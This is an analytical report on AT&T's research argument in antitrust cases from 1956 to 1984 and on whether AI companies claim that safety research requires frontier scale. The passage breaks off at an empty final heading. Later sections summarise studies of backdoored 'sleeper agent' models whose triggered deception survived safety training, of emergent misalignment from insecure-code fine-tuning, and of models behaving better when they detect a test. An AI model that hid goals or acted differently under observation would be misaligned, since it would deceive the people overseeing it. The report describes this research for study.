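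Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, studied these licences with a similar matching method. After the symposium, citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135% relative to the comparison group. Citations did not rise further when the decree abolished the royalties in 1956, so for the transistor, being able to get a licence seems to have mattered more than its price. When Nagler and colleagues repeated the study of the 1956 decree without transistor patents, the gain was still about 17%, so the transistor cannot account for the earlier result.

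The 135% figure is much less certain than the direction of the effect. It rests on 72 patents, and few inventions of the time were comparable to the transistor. The 2017 working paper used a broader definition of transistor patents and estimated a rise of 52%. Nagler and colleagues could not tell whether, without the licences, the additional inventions would never have existed or would only have come later.

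The training helped, as did the patents. Relative to their usual patenting, companies that attended the symposia increased their follow-on inventions the most, but inventors who had not attended produced most of the total increase. Jack Kilby, an engineer who took the course, later co-invented the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on a single chip. Sony was a struggling young company when it bought a licence in 1953, and within a few years it had an internationally successful pocket radio.

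AT&T probably had two reasons to license the transistor generously. Historians have argued that its managers did not want to draw attention to the company's market power while the government was suing it. Jack Morton, who led Bell Labs' work on producing transistors at scale, also favoured licensing because AT&T could learn from improvements made elsewhere. Still, AT&T had often used its patents to bargain with rivals, and it might well have done so with the transistor if there had been no lawsuit.

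Watzinger and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, as calling the suit "one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry", because it allowed independent chip manufacturers "to really get started". Moore directly linked Bell Labs' liberal licensing to the departure of people such as Gordon Teal, who joined Texas Instruments, and William Shockley, whose company in Palo Alto began the growth of Silicon Valley.

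Moore had worked for Shockley and knew the early industry firsthand, but he could not know what AT&T would have done without the suit. The patent evidence supports his claim about licensing better than his claim about departures, because most of the extra inventions came from people with no connection to Bell. However, patent counts are a poor measure of how much Shockley's move mattered, because a few former employees can start an industry without filing many patents.

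AT&T could fairly point to the transistor as a public benefit of Bell Labs, but much of that benefit came from companies outside the Bell System. Those companies could use the transistor because AT&T licensed it widely while trying to avoid a breakup.

### Did losing the patents harm Bell Labs?

Bell Labs kept inventing after the decree made AT&T give away inventions. Its staff grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960 and 15,000 in 1965. Watzinger and colleagues estimated how many patents the Bell System would have filed if it had kept pace with other established companies in its fields, and found that it filed only slightly fewer. The Bell System built on its own freed patents less often than before, but other companies' use of them rose by about three times as much as Bell's fell.

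The decree did change what Bell Labs worked on. AT&T could no longer enter most other industries, and a larger share of its patents after 1956 concerned communications. This may have been a loss, since many of the patents freed by the decree had proved useful in other industries.

AT&T had little reason to cut its research, since it could still charge royalties on new patents and recover most of its costs from telephone customers. An unregulated company that expected to lose its future patents too might have cut back.

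Another case suggests that compulsory licensing need not discourage invention. During the First World War, the United States let American firms use German-owned patents without the owners' consent. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that this was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany. But it was a wartime measure, and companies may not have expected it to happen again.

### Inventions that AT&T held back

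AT&T's control over an invention could also keep it from the public entirely, and the clearest example is magnetic recording. Bell Labs began funding research on it in 1930, and by 1934 the engineer Clarence Hickman had built a telephone answering machine that worked in limited field trials. Outside firms, including the Dictaphone Corporation, were pressing Bell to make magnetic recorders, but AT&T's managers decided not to develop the technology commercially.

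The historian Mark Clark found company memoranda, summarised by Saunders and Levine, in which managers expected that businesspeople negotiating deals and callers discussing illegal or immoral matters would avoid the telephone if calls could be recorded. Tim Wu's essay in Communications of the ACM cites an estimate that about two-thirds of all calls were obscene, indecent or ethically dubious. Wiretapping was legal at the time, and AT&T expected recorders to make people still more anxious about privacy. It also wanted to keep other companies' devices off its lines, and it knew that entering new markets would attract antitrust attention.

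Some of this was reasonable, since people do speak more carefully when they know someone is recording them, and AT&T had good cause to be nervous about antitrust law. But customers could have decided for themselves whether an answering machine was worth the loss of privacy. This case fits Saunders and Levine's definition of suppression much better than Bell's thousands of unused patents do, because the machine worked and other firms wanted the technology.

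Wu probably overstated the delay, though. He emphasised that answering machines did not become common in American homes until the 1980s, almost fifty years after Hickman's invention. But companies offered magnetic answering machines in the United States from 1953, according to *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* (1995), a history of an earlier magnetic recorder. Machines based on the phonograph had existed since the 1920s, although AT&T's opposition confined them to large firms' private telephone systems. People outside AT&T also worked on magnetic recording. The Danish engineer Valdemar Poulsen had invented it in 1898, and during the Second World War the American government paid two other organisations to develop recorders for the military.

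Saunders and Levine also accuse AT&T of suppressing wireless telephony for more than forty years. In 1909 John Carty, an AT&T engineer, argued for intensive research on radio because it might threaten the telephone. In 1926 AT&T agreed to leave broadcasting to RCA and its partners in return for exclusive rights to their patents on two-way wireless telephony. Both are good evidence that AT&T wanted to control the field, but weaker evidence that it kept a workable service from the public. Mobile telephones also needed radio frequencies, which only the government could assign. Saunders and Levine say only that they "suspect" AT&T wanted to protect its existing equipment and keep out new competitors.

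In the 1960s AT&T also rejected packet switching, a method the internet later used, which sends data in small separate blocks. Paul Baran, who had helped to invent it, spent years trying to interest the company, and recalled that its engineers thought he did not understand how the telephone system worked. This looks more like overconfidence than suppression, but the result was similar, because AT&T ran nearly the whole network and an inventor it turned down had few other places to go.

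### Does a monopoly do more research?

The claim that funding research on this scale requires protection from competitors has some support in economics. Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that large firms with some market power are an important source of technical progress, because they can pay for expensive research and expect to profit from it before competitors copy the results.

In 1959, Richard Nelson made the narrower argument that companies tend to spend too little on basic science, because nobody can predict what it will be useful for and other firms can often exploit the results. He argued that a company with many different activities has a better chance of using whatever its scientists find. According to Watzinger and colleagues, AT&T reasoned similarly, expecting basic science to eventually yield products for some part of the large Bell System.

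Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopoly can also have less to gain from an invention, because it already earns a profit that the invention would partly replace. Suppose that customers would take 100,000 telephones if they were free and 1,000 fewer for every dollar added to the price, and that a new process cuts the cost of making each telephone from $60 to $50.

- A monopoly with the old process does best by charging $80. It sells 20,000 telephones and earns $400,000. With the new process it charges $75, sells 25,000 and earns $625,000. The invention is worth $225,000 to it.
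- Competing manufacturers with the old process charge $60, sell 40,000 telephones between them and earn no profit beyond their costs. An inventor who patents the new process can charge them almost $10 a telephone to use it. The invention is worth nearly $400,000 to the inventor.

Arrow's comparison assumes that nobody can take the monopoly's market. If a competitor might get the invention first, the monopoly could also lose its existing profit, so it has a strong reason to do the research. Carty's proposal to study radio is a good example. But a company that does research to keep others out can achieve that without selling anything new.

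Nelson's theory helps explain why AT&T paid for physics with no obvious use, while Arrow's helps explain why it was slow to adopt inventions that threatened its existing equipment or revenue. Regulation complicates both theories, because AT&T could recover much of its research spending through telephone rates but might have to pass any savings on to customers when regulators next reviewed those rates. It therefore risked less on research than an unregulated monopoly would, and also stood to gain less.

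Economists still disagree about how much competition helps innovation. In *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023), the American think tank EIG relied on the theory that firms innovate to get ahead of close rivals, and blamed slowing business growth mainly on obstacles to the spread of knowledge. ITIF, another think tank, rejected this model in *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024).

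Theoretical work by Daron Acemoglu and Ufuk Akcigit also suggests that compulsory licensing has two opposing effects on research. It encourages research by helping lagging firms catch up, which makes more industries competitive, but discourages it by shortening the time for which a leading firm can profit from being ahead. Watzinger and colleagues argued that the 1956 decree had almost entirely the first effect outside telecommunications. AT&T did not compete in those industries, and the new firms that used its patents could still fully protect their own inventions.

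The decree is therefore good evidence about access to inventions but poor evidence about what it takes to produce them. AT&T did not need exclusive control of its older patents to keep Bell Labs running, and other companies made more use of those patents once they were free to use. But telephone customers still paid for the laboratory, and AT&T still owned it, the factory and most of the network. Schumpeter or Nelson could have accepted every figure in the study and still argued that a smaller company would never have produced the transistor.

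Testing the funding claim requires a case in which the monopoly itself ended, and the 1984 breakup comes closer to that than the 1956 decree does. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that American patenting in telecommunications rose by 19% after the breakup, even though the former Bell companies' own patenting fell by 24%.

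## Why did the research argument fail to prevent the breakup of 1984?

AT&T made its research argument more fully in the case that led to the breakup than ever before. It called physicists, economists and former defence officials to explain why Bell Labs needed the Bell System, and the judge agreed with much of what they said. AT&T still lost its local telephone companies. By then the Justice Department had settled on a plan that kept Bell Labs, Western Electric and the long-distance network together, so most of AT&T's research evidence no longer counted strongly against a breakup.

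### The suit of 1974

The Justice Department sued AT&T in Washington on 20 November 1974. Attorney General William Saxbe said he was "fully aware of the service that the Bell System has provided" but thought he had to enforce the law (U.S. Department of Justice, 1974).

The 1949 suit had been about telephone equipment. The new one also covered telephone service, especially long-distance, where other companies were trying to compete. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* accused AT&T of obstructing long-distance companies, satellite operators and mobile radio firms that wanted to connect to its network, as well as customers who wanted to attach their own equipment. It also accused AT&T of making the Bell companies buy nearly everything from Western Electric.

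Rival long-distance companies needed these connections because they had to reach customers over Bell's local lines. Judge Harold Greene, who tried the case, gave the example of a customer whose only office was in St Louis and who wanted lines to Chicago and on to Bethesda, Maryland. The customer might have used a rival's line to Chicago and AT&T's line from there. But AT&T let a rival's line join its network only at the customer's own premises, and this customer had none in Chicago, so it had to buy the whole route to Bethesda from AT&T.

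AT&T also required a protective device between its network and other firms' equipment, but not for identical equipment it sold itself. Some experts, including a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, thought the network needed this protection. But when the FCC replaced the devices with a system of technical certification, the network kept working, and AT&T could not prove at trial that the change had done any harm. That was a good reason to be wary of AT&T's other predictions of harm from competition.

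The government wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, which might then have to split into competing firms. It also wanted to separate some or all of the Long Lines department from some or all of the operating companies. It named Bell Labs as a defendant but made no separate request about it. History of Computer Communications describes that question as deferred, though the Justice Department would eventually have had to settle it because Western Electric owned half of the laboratory. The government later changed its demands several times, and at some points also asked for parts of Bell Labs.

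### What did AT&T's witnesses argue?

The trial began in January 1981, after years of delay over jurisdiction and documents. The government called nearly 100 witnesses, and from August AT&T called about 250. The Online Archive of California's guide lists the testimony that most concerned Western Electric, whose staff helped to draft it. The witnesses may have been sincere, but their statements were part of a case that the company had planned.

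Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow, former Bell Labs physicists known for their work on the laser, testified about how the Bell System's integration helped technology progress. David Packard, the chairman of Hewlett-Packard, and Edward David, who ran Exxon's research company, testified on the same subject. Several economists, including David Teece of Stanford, gave economic reasons for keeping the System integrated. Harold Brown, a former Secretary of Defense, spoke about national security.

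AT&T argued mainly that its researchers did well because they worked with a manufacturer, Western Electric, and the people who ran the local and long-distance networks. To support this, it called experts to compare the Bell System with other arrangements, including the electricity industry, military procurement and foreign telephone systems. These comparisons were more useful than praise for Bell Labs, because only they could show that its structure mattered. But some were awkward for AT&T. One expert compared the Bell System with the aircraft industry, where airlines buy from independent manufacturers, and aircraft had improved enormously under that arrangement.

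The government expected to present its rebuttal between late January and 10 February 1982, but the two sides settled first, so Greene never heard its full reply to AT&T's research witnesses. The government's main evidence was about how AT&T had treated its rivals, not about research. Greene could have believed everything Townes said about Bell Labs and still concluded that AT&T had illegally kept other companies out of the long-distance business.

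Greene thought the government's evidence was strongest on long distance. Its evidence on equipment purchases consisted of only sixteen episodes, and he did not find it overwhelming. In September 1981 he dismissed the claims about Western Electric's pricing but let the rest of the case continue. So the government had a weaker case for taking away Western Electric, which worked closely with Bell Labs, than for taking away the local companies.

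### Why did Baxter refuse to drop the case?

The Defense Department had helped AT&T keep Western Electric in the 1950s, and in 1981 it again wanted the Justice Department to drop its case. The decision fell to William Baxter, a Stanford law professor who became head of the Antitrust Division that February. According to Watzinger and Schnitzer, he resisted continuous pressure to settle from the Defense Department and the Reagan administration, and said he would litigate "to the eyeballs".

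Baxter was in a strong position to refuse. History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement* recounts that by 1981 his two superiors at the Justice Department, including the Attorney General, had withdrawn from the case because of conflicts of interest. That left him as the department's senior official on the case, reporting to the White House. In 1953, by contrast, the Attorney General himself had wanted to be rid of the AT&T case.

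Baxter believed that regulation gave AT&T a motive to monopolise that an unregulated company would not have. Regulators limited what it could earn from local telephone service, but it could earn more in less regulated businesses if it used the local network to keep competitors out of them. The economist Roger Noll wrote in *The Future of Telecommunications Regulation* that AT&T could refuse to connect a rival, make its network incompatible with the rival's equipment, or tie the rival up in regulatory proceedings. Noll added that regulators based the company's allowed profit on its total costs, which gave it a reason to keep even unprofitable business.

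Watzinger and Schnitzer are more cautious about this theory. They call AT&T's incentive to exclude rivals debatable, partly because the FCC was supposed to prevent such conduct. But two former heads of the FCC bureau that regulated AT&T testified that the commission had never been able to do so effectively. One of them was Bernard Strassburg, who had expressed similar doubts that the commissioners cut from their 1955 letter to the Justice Department.

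Baxter's remedy followed from his theory. At his first meeting with Howard Trienens, AT&T's general counsel, he said that AT&T should give up the operating companies, keep Long Lines, Bell Labs and Western Electric, and compete. This was close to the option that the Justice Department had overlooked in 1949, and it avoided AT&T's old objection to splitting the team that did military work.

The military could also have objected that it needed a single national network. According to Representative Marc Marks, AT&T argued at trial that divestiture would impair the network and endanger national defence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Modification of Final Judgment*, the text of the settlement, required the separated local companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. This dealt with the need for coordination without keeping all the companies under one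 owner.

### The settlement of 1982

AT&T had two strong reasons to accept Baxter's terms by the end of 1981. Congress was working on a communications law that might have treated the company more harshly, and AT&T wanted to escape the 1956 decree, which kept it out of the computer business. The two sides signed the settlement on 8 January 1982. It was nearly the reverse of what the government had wanted in 1949:

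| | Government's request, 1949 | Government's request, 1974 | Settlement, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Electric | Becomes three independent companies | Leaves AT&T, and splits further if necessary | Stays with AT&T |
| Bell Labs | AT&T becomes sole owner | No separate request | Stays with AT&T |
| Long Lines | No change | Separates from some or all operating companies | Stays with AT&T |
| Operating companies | Stay with AT&T but buy by competitive bidding | Some or all might become independent | Become seven independent regional companies |
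| Limits on AT&T's other business | None | None | AT&T escapes the limits set in 1956 |

AT&T gave up about two-thirds of the Bell System's plant, worth more than $80 billion, and about half of its million employees. The new regional companies could not manufacture equipment, and they had to give every long-distance company the same quality of connection as AT&T. Until September 1987, Bell Labs had to provide any research they ordered that they needed to carry out the settlement.

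Charles Brown, AT&T's chairman, explained the agreement to Congress on 26 January. According to the hearing record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Proposed Antitrust Settlement of U.S. v. A.T. & T* (1982), he called the decree "Draconian" and said divestiture "goes down very hard". But he also said the settlement would preserve "the free flow of technology from the Bell Laboratories". He thought keeping Bell Labs and Western Electric with the long-distance network, and lifting the old restrictions, would help the United States stay ahead in information technology.

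A few weeks earlier, AT&T had been telling a court that research benefited from the whole structure of the Bell System, including its links with the local companies. Brown was now defending a much weaker claim about integration, that research needed a factory and a network but not necessarily the local network. He may have been making the best of a bad deal, and he could hardly have told Congress that he had just signed away the future of Bell Labs. But his testimony shows that when AT&T had to choose, it valued Bell Labs and Western Electric more than the local companies.

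When Greene reviewed the settlement in August 1982, he wrote that there was "considerable merit" in AT&T's argument that its structure had helped Bell Labs. He accepted that separating the laboratory from both manufacturing and service could harm research, and this was one of his reasons for preferring Baxter's plan to taking Bell Labs and Western Electric away from AT&T. The research argument failed to save the Bell System, but it helped to justify keeping Bell Labs and Western Electric inside AT&T.

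Greene expected research on local telephone equipment to continue because the local companies would be Western Electric's largest potential customers. Western Electric would have to win their orders on price and quality, which might give Bell Labs a stronger reason to improve its designs. In a footnote, he wrote that AT&T's agreement to the divestiture made its witnesses' dire predictions look "vastly overrated". This judgment was premature, since the breakup had not happened yet and a company may accept a harmful settlement to avoid a worse one.

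He also had a reason for approving the breakup that no amount of good research could have overcome. He thought it was contrary to the American political system for one company to control an industry as important as telecommunications. He said AT&T's managers had mostly been careful with this power, but nobody could guarantee that their successors would be.

### Did Bell Labs decline?

The breakup took effect on 1 January 1984 and ended the license contract. Morris Tanenbaum of AT&T had warned California's regulators that much of Bell Labs' research would probably stop without the money from that contract. In *Bell system R&D activities* (1987), A. Michael Noll found no major change in staffing or funding as a result of the breakup. He was less confident about the future, because competition might make AT&T more secretive about its research and make research funding less stable.

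Fortune magazine, which Watzinger and Schnitzer quote, reported that AT&T's research and development budget grew from about $2 billion a year at the breakup to about $2.7 billion in 1988, a rise of nearly a fifth after inflation. About 10% of Bell Labs' budget still went to basic research. Ian Ross, the president of Bell Labs, had testified for AT&T about the benefits of its structure and the harm that divestiture would do. After the breakup, he told the magazine that ideas were becoming products about 30% faster and that the laboratory had "a greater sense of urgency". He had an interest in sounding confident, but the budget figures suggest that the early fears were wrong.

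These years are only a partial test of the claim that such research needs a protected monopoly. AT&T still took around 77% of long-distance revenue in 1981, and its local customers did not all change suppliers at once. Roger Noll pointed out that the settlement left a regulated long-distance monopoly joined to a largely unregulated manufacturer and laboratory. AT&T in the mid-1980s was therefore smaller and faced more competition, but it was still far from an ordinary competitive firm.

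The patent record of the former Bell companies is less favourable. Watzinger and Schnitzer used the synthetic control method to estimate how many patents the Bell System would have filed if it had stayed whole. They based the estimate on the mix of companies whose patenting had most closely followed Bell's up to 1981, which was 49% IBM, 40% Kodak and 11% General Electric. After the breakup was announced, AT&T and the other successor companies together filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the estimate. The Bell System had averaged about 450 a year from 1970 to 1981.

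But the successors filed about 16 more highly cited patents a year than expected, up from an average of about 43. Watzinger and Schnitzer counted a patent as highly cited if it ranked in the top 10% of its field and year by citations from later patents. They concluded that Bell had concentrated on more important inventions.

Both results depend on how well the substitute represents Bell. IBM was also the target of an antitrust suit, which the government dropped on the day of the AT&T settlement. For the highly cited patents, the closest match was a quite different mix of companies, led by General Motors and DuPont. The figures cover the regional companies as well as Bell Labs, so the total could fall without Bell Labs doing less. Tech Monitor reported that Greene later ruled, after AT&T asked him to clarify the settlement, that the ban on manufacturing by the regional companies extended to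 research, development and design. Some of the missing patents may therefore be for inventions that the regional companies were not allowed to develop.

Scientists later won four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the highest award in computer science, for work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990. Watzinger and Schnitzer take this as a sign that pathbreaking basic research continued. It did continue, but some of the prizewinning work came before the breakup took effect, and the rest relied on people and laboratories that AT&T had paid for as a monopoly. A company could keep winning prizes for decades after cutting its support for young physicists.

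The 1984 breakup probably contributed to the later cuts at Bell Labs by ending the laboratory's guaranteed income, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In 1996 AT&T voluntarily spun off its equipment business as Lucent Technologies, which took most of Bell Labs with it, and the laboratory shrank considerably after the telecommunications industry crashed in the early 2000s.

### Did telecommunications innovation decline?

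A decline at Bell Labs would matter less to the public if other companies more than made up for it. To test this, Watzinger and Schnitzer used much the same method as the study of the 1956 decree, but compared whole technologies instead of single patents. They classed 232 technologies as related to telecommunications because Bell had received at least five patents in each from 1965 to 1974, and compared these with 6,144 others in the same 75 broader classes. They used American inventors' patents and took 1981 as the starting point.

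Telecommunications patents and the comparison patents had followed nearly the same path from 1970 until the settlement. From 1982 to 1990, telecommunications patents rose by an average of 14.2 a year more than the comparison patents in each class. Across 75 classes, that is 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all patents granted to American inventors. This total includes the fall in patenting by the former Bell companies.

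| Patents filed, 1982–90 | Estimated effect | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| All American telecommunications patents | +19% | +7% to +31% |
| The same, without Bell's patents | +21% | +8% to +34% |
| Former Bell companies' patents | −24% | −33% to −15% |
| Former Bell companies' highly cited patents | +37% | +30% to +44% |

Companies might have filed more patents without inventing more, particularly since Congress created a new patent appeals court in 1982. Watzinger and Schnitzer therefore looked at research spending by 78 companies outside the Bell System. Among those in telecommunications, spending rose from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983, an increase that similar industries did not share. They also found that the average quality of patents did not fall.

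The breakup also opened the market that had stayed closed after 1956. The former Bell companies bought 92% of their telecommunications equipment from Western Electric in 1982, but only 58% in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. Patenting rose once rivals had customers, which makes it more likely that their exclusion from the market had held back telephone innovation after the 1956 decree.

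About 63% of the additional patents came from firms that had patented before 1981, mostly in the same class of technology. After the 1956 decree, by contrast, young and small companies had accounted for most of the gain. Apparently some experienced firms could already invent telephone equipment and had been waiting for a market.

Inventors also tried a wider range of approaches after the breakup. Watzinger and Schnitzer counted how many of the patent system's smallest categories received at least one patent each year, and found that the number rose by about 7% in telecommunications relative to other fields. Without Bell's patents, the increase was about 9%. They suggest that Bell Labs had been trying too few approaches. This is plausible, given that AT&T had turned down both the answering machine and packet switching, although a 7% increase is modest.

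The main weakness of the study is that much else was changing in telecommunications at the same time. Computers were merging with telephone equipment, the FCC had loosened its rules on data services in 1980, and software had become easier to patent in 1981. When Watzinger and Schnitzer left out software and data patents, the increase was still 16%. They also got similar results when they used the patents of foreign telephone companies, such as Ericsson and NTT, to define telecommunications technology. These checks rule out the simplest alternative explanations, but digital technology could have affected telephone equipment in ways that don't appear in a patent's category.

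The settlement also separated the local companies, guaranteed equal connections for AT&T's rivals and let AT&T enter new businesses, all at once, so the study cannot show how much each change contributed. Even the old Bell Labs very rarely made a discovery as important as the transistor, so a count of patents over nine years would not reveal whether the country had lost one. AT&T's warning could still be right about that kind of research, though the evidence points strongly against it for telecommunications as a whole.

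## Do AI companies tell competition authorities that safety research needs their scale?

AT&T told judges and officials that the public would lose Bell Labs' research if they broke up the company. An AI company is doing the same thing only if it passes four tests:

- Audience: it is speaking to a body with power over it, such as a court, a regulator or a competition authority.
- Dependence: it claims that its safety research depends on its size or structure.
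- Request: it asks that body for something, such as permission to stay whole.
- Result: it gets what it asked for, at least partly because of the claim.

AT&T passed all four tests in the 1950s, although a friendlier administration probably helped it more than Bell Labs did. Praising a safety team in public isn't enough to pass, since nearly every company praises its own research. The result test is hard to apply because officials seldom reveal which argument persuaded them, so it makes sense to check first whether anyone made the argument.

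### What market position are the companies defending?

No AI company dominates its market as the Bell System did. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) counted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and perhaps xAI, as the companies working at the frontier. Each has a place in this small group to defend, along with the money and computing power that keep it there. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the AI commentator Zvi, put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

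Scholars disagree about whether this group will shrink to one. A market is a natural monopoly if one company can serve it more cheaply than two could:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Here C is the cost of producing a given amount, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts the two companies produce. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has this structure, because training a leading model is very expensive and answering a question with it is cheap. If training costs $10 billion and answering every customer's questions costs another $5 billion, one company can serve the market for $15 billion, while two that each train a model must spend a total of $25 billion. Narechania and Sitaraman also expect the leader's users to supply data that improves its model, which attracts more users.

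Goldstein and Salib reply that a follower doesn't have to spend $10 billion. Each further gain in ability takes a much larger increase in computing, and training methods keep getting more efficient, so a company that waits six months can match today's best model for a fraction of the price. If the follower in the example spends $1 billion, the two companies' total cost is $16 billion and a monopoly would save very little. They also think user data has mattered less since late 2024, because developers now improve their models largely by training them on problems with checkable answers.

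This is convincing for the market of the past few years, but it assumes that followers will stay close. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). At double the pace, a follower six months behind is as far behind in ability as a follower a year behind used to be. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Anthropic had not released the models that provided this help, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so rivals could not use or copy them. But followers can also use AI in their own research, and nobody yet knows whether the gap will grow.

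Competition authorities have so far worried less about AI developers than about the technology giants Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply money and computing to developers that might otherwise become their rivals. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 revenue through sales by its big technology partners, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, defended these partnerships as a sensible division of labour between companies with capital and companies with expertise. He pointed out that developers usually deal with several of the giants at once, which makes it harder for any one giant to shut out competitors.

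### How the frontier claim developed

OpenAI, then a nonprofit, made an early version of the claim that safety depends on a developer's scale in its April 2018 charter. It wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocating for good policy and safety would not be enough to influence AI's effect on society. But it also promised to stop competing with and start assisting another safety-conscious project if that project came close to building human-level AI first, which suggests OpenAI didn't think safety depended on its own scale.

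Anthropic gave a more technical reason in its March 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*. It expected the most serious safety problems to appear only in systems near human ability, and it thought some safety methods would work only on large models. It also admitted that building such models to study them might speed up a dangerous technology. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* called the same belief the paradox at the centre of the company that year.

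In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to halt training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. In its new policy, quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, it warned that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, "responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research". AT&T made a similar argument when it warned that a breakup would destroy Bell Labs. But Anthropic was defending its own change of policy to the public, and no authority had ordered it to pause.

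Anthropic made the claim to investors in the prospectus for its planned share offering, which it filed publicly on 26 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* read the prospectus as suggesting that Anthropic was the company best placed to deal with AI's dangers. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company presented the share sale as a step towards reducing those dangers. Anthropic also used its mission to defend a structure in which its seven founders will together hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The draft prospectus called them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

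Anthropic has told investors that its safety mission justifies concentrated control. That argument concerns governance and doesn't show that a laboratory must be large to do good research. Anthropic also told investors that it could not promise to achieve its purpose, which is a standard legal precaution.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tied safety to capable models but said little about the size of the company. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) favoured safety methods that work better as models become more capable, and argued for learning from how people use the company's products. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published the same year, concentrated on techniques that developers could add to their existing training methods. Both positions imply that safety researchers should work closely with the people who build the models.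 AT&T likewise argued that Bell Labs should work closely with Western Electric, but it also said that one company had to own both.

### Does the research really need a frontier company?

There is a good technical case for studying the most capable models, because some dangerous behaviour requires abilities that weaker models lack. For example, a model must be able to tell when it is being tested to behave better during the test. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus described possible awareness of this kind as a significant limit on the company's ability to judge whether its models are safe. Researchers could not have studied this problem properly in the much weaker models of 2020.

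Some safety methods also use one AI system to criticise or supervise another, which weak models do poorly. Testing whether a change in training makes a model more honest requires the ability to change its training, which ordinary customers don't have.

An Anthropic experiment illustrates both the case for large models and its limits. In 2023 the researcher Evan Hubinger was building a version of the company's model Claude with a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether standard safety training would remove the deception. His colleague Jared Kaplan warned him that it might, because simple deception is inefficient. *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and his colleagues published in January 2024, reported that safety training often failed to remove bad behaviour that they had trained models to show in response to a particular trigger. The behaviour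 persisted most in the largest models.

That result supports the claim that size matters, since a laboratory with only small models might have reached a more reassuring conclusion. But the largest models in the study were much weaker than those anyone can now download. If Goldstein and Salib are right that downloadable models trail the frontier by about six months, an outside laboratory could repeat almost any such experiment after that delay. How much the delay matters depends on how quickly the danger grows. Six months is tolerable for basic research into how deception works, but far too long for deciding whether to release a model next week.

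Outsiders have also made important discoveries without training a frontier model from scratch. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that further training a model only to write insecure computer code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They found the effect in freely available models and in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they modified through a service OpenAI sold. OpenAI could have withdrawn that service, so outside research of this kind partly depends on the companies' goodwill.

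Anthropic's own figures suggest that much safety work doesn't need especially large amounts of computing power. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing it used for AI research went to safety. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company warned that this was an imperfect measure of effort because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing. That's a fair point, but it counts against the claim that safety research needs an AI company's scale, because a university or a government institute can also hire experts.

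Frontier models may take less computing than most people assumed, which would make the frontier somewhat less dependent on scale. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold some regulators use to identify the largest models. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. However, the operation count for a single training run excludes failed experiments and the salaries of the people who found the better algorithms, so it doesn't show that a small laboratory could have built the same models.

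Parmy Olson objected more sweepingly that the companies' reasoning is circular and impossible to disprove, because they build dangerous systems to learn how to make such systems safe (Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*). She is too harsh about the research, since anyone can check whether a finding in small models also holds in large ones. Her criticism is stronger against the claim that everyone is safer if a particular company leads. Anthropic had written in June that a slowdown could leave people less safe if it allowed the least cautious developers to catch up. Testing that would require knowing how the race would have gone without Anthropic.

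Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argues that a leading company can set an example. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in those practices. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that he accepts this can work from second place. Yet a critic, Nathan Calvin, attributed the remark "you can't do safety from second place" to Anthropic, in a list reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic reportedly said this after the White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), six companies made voluntary safety commitments.

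If the quotation is accurate, it is the clearest claim any of these companies has made in a political setting that safety research depends on their scale. But the quotation is second-hand, lacks the rest of the statement, and is hard to reconcile with Amodei's own position.

The technical evidence supports the view that some urgent safety research needs early and deep access to frontier models, a narrower claim than the companies sometimes make. A developer can give outsiders that access, or a government can require it, without deciding how large the developer should be.

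### What have companies told courts and regulators?

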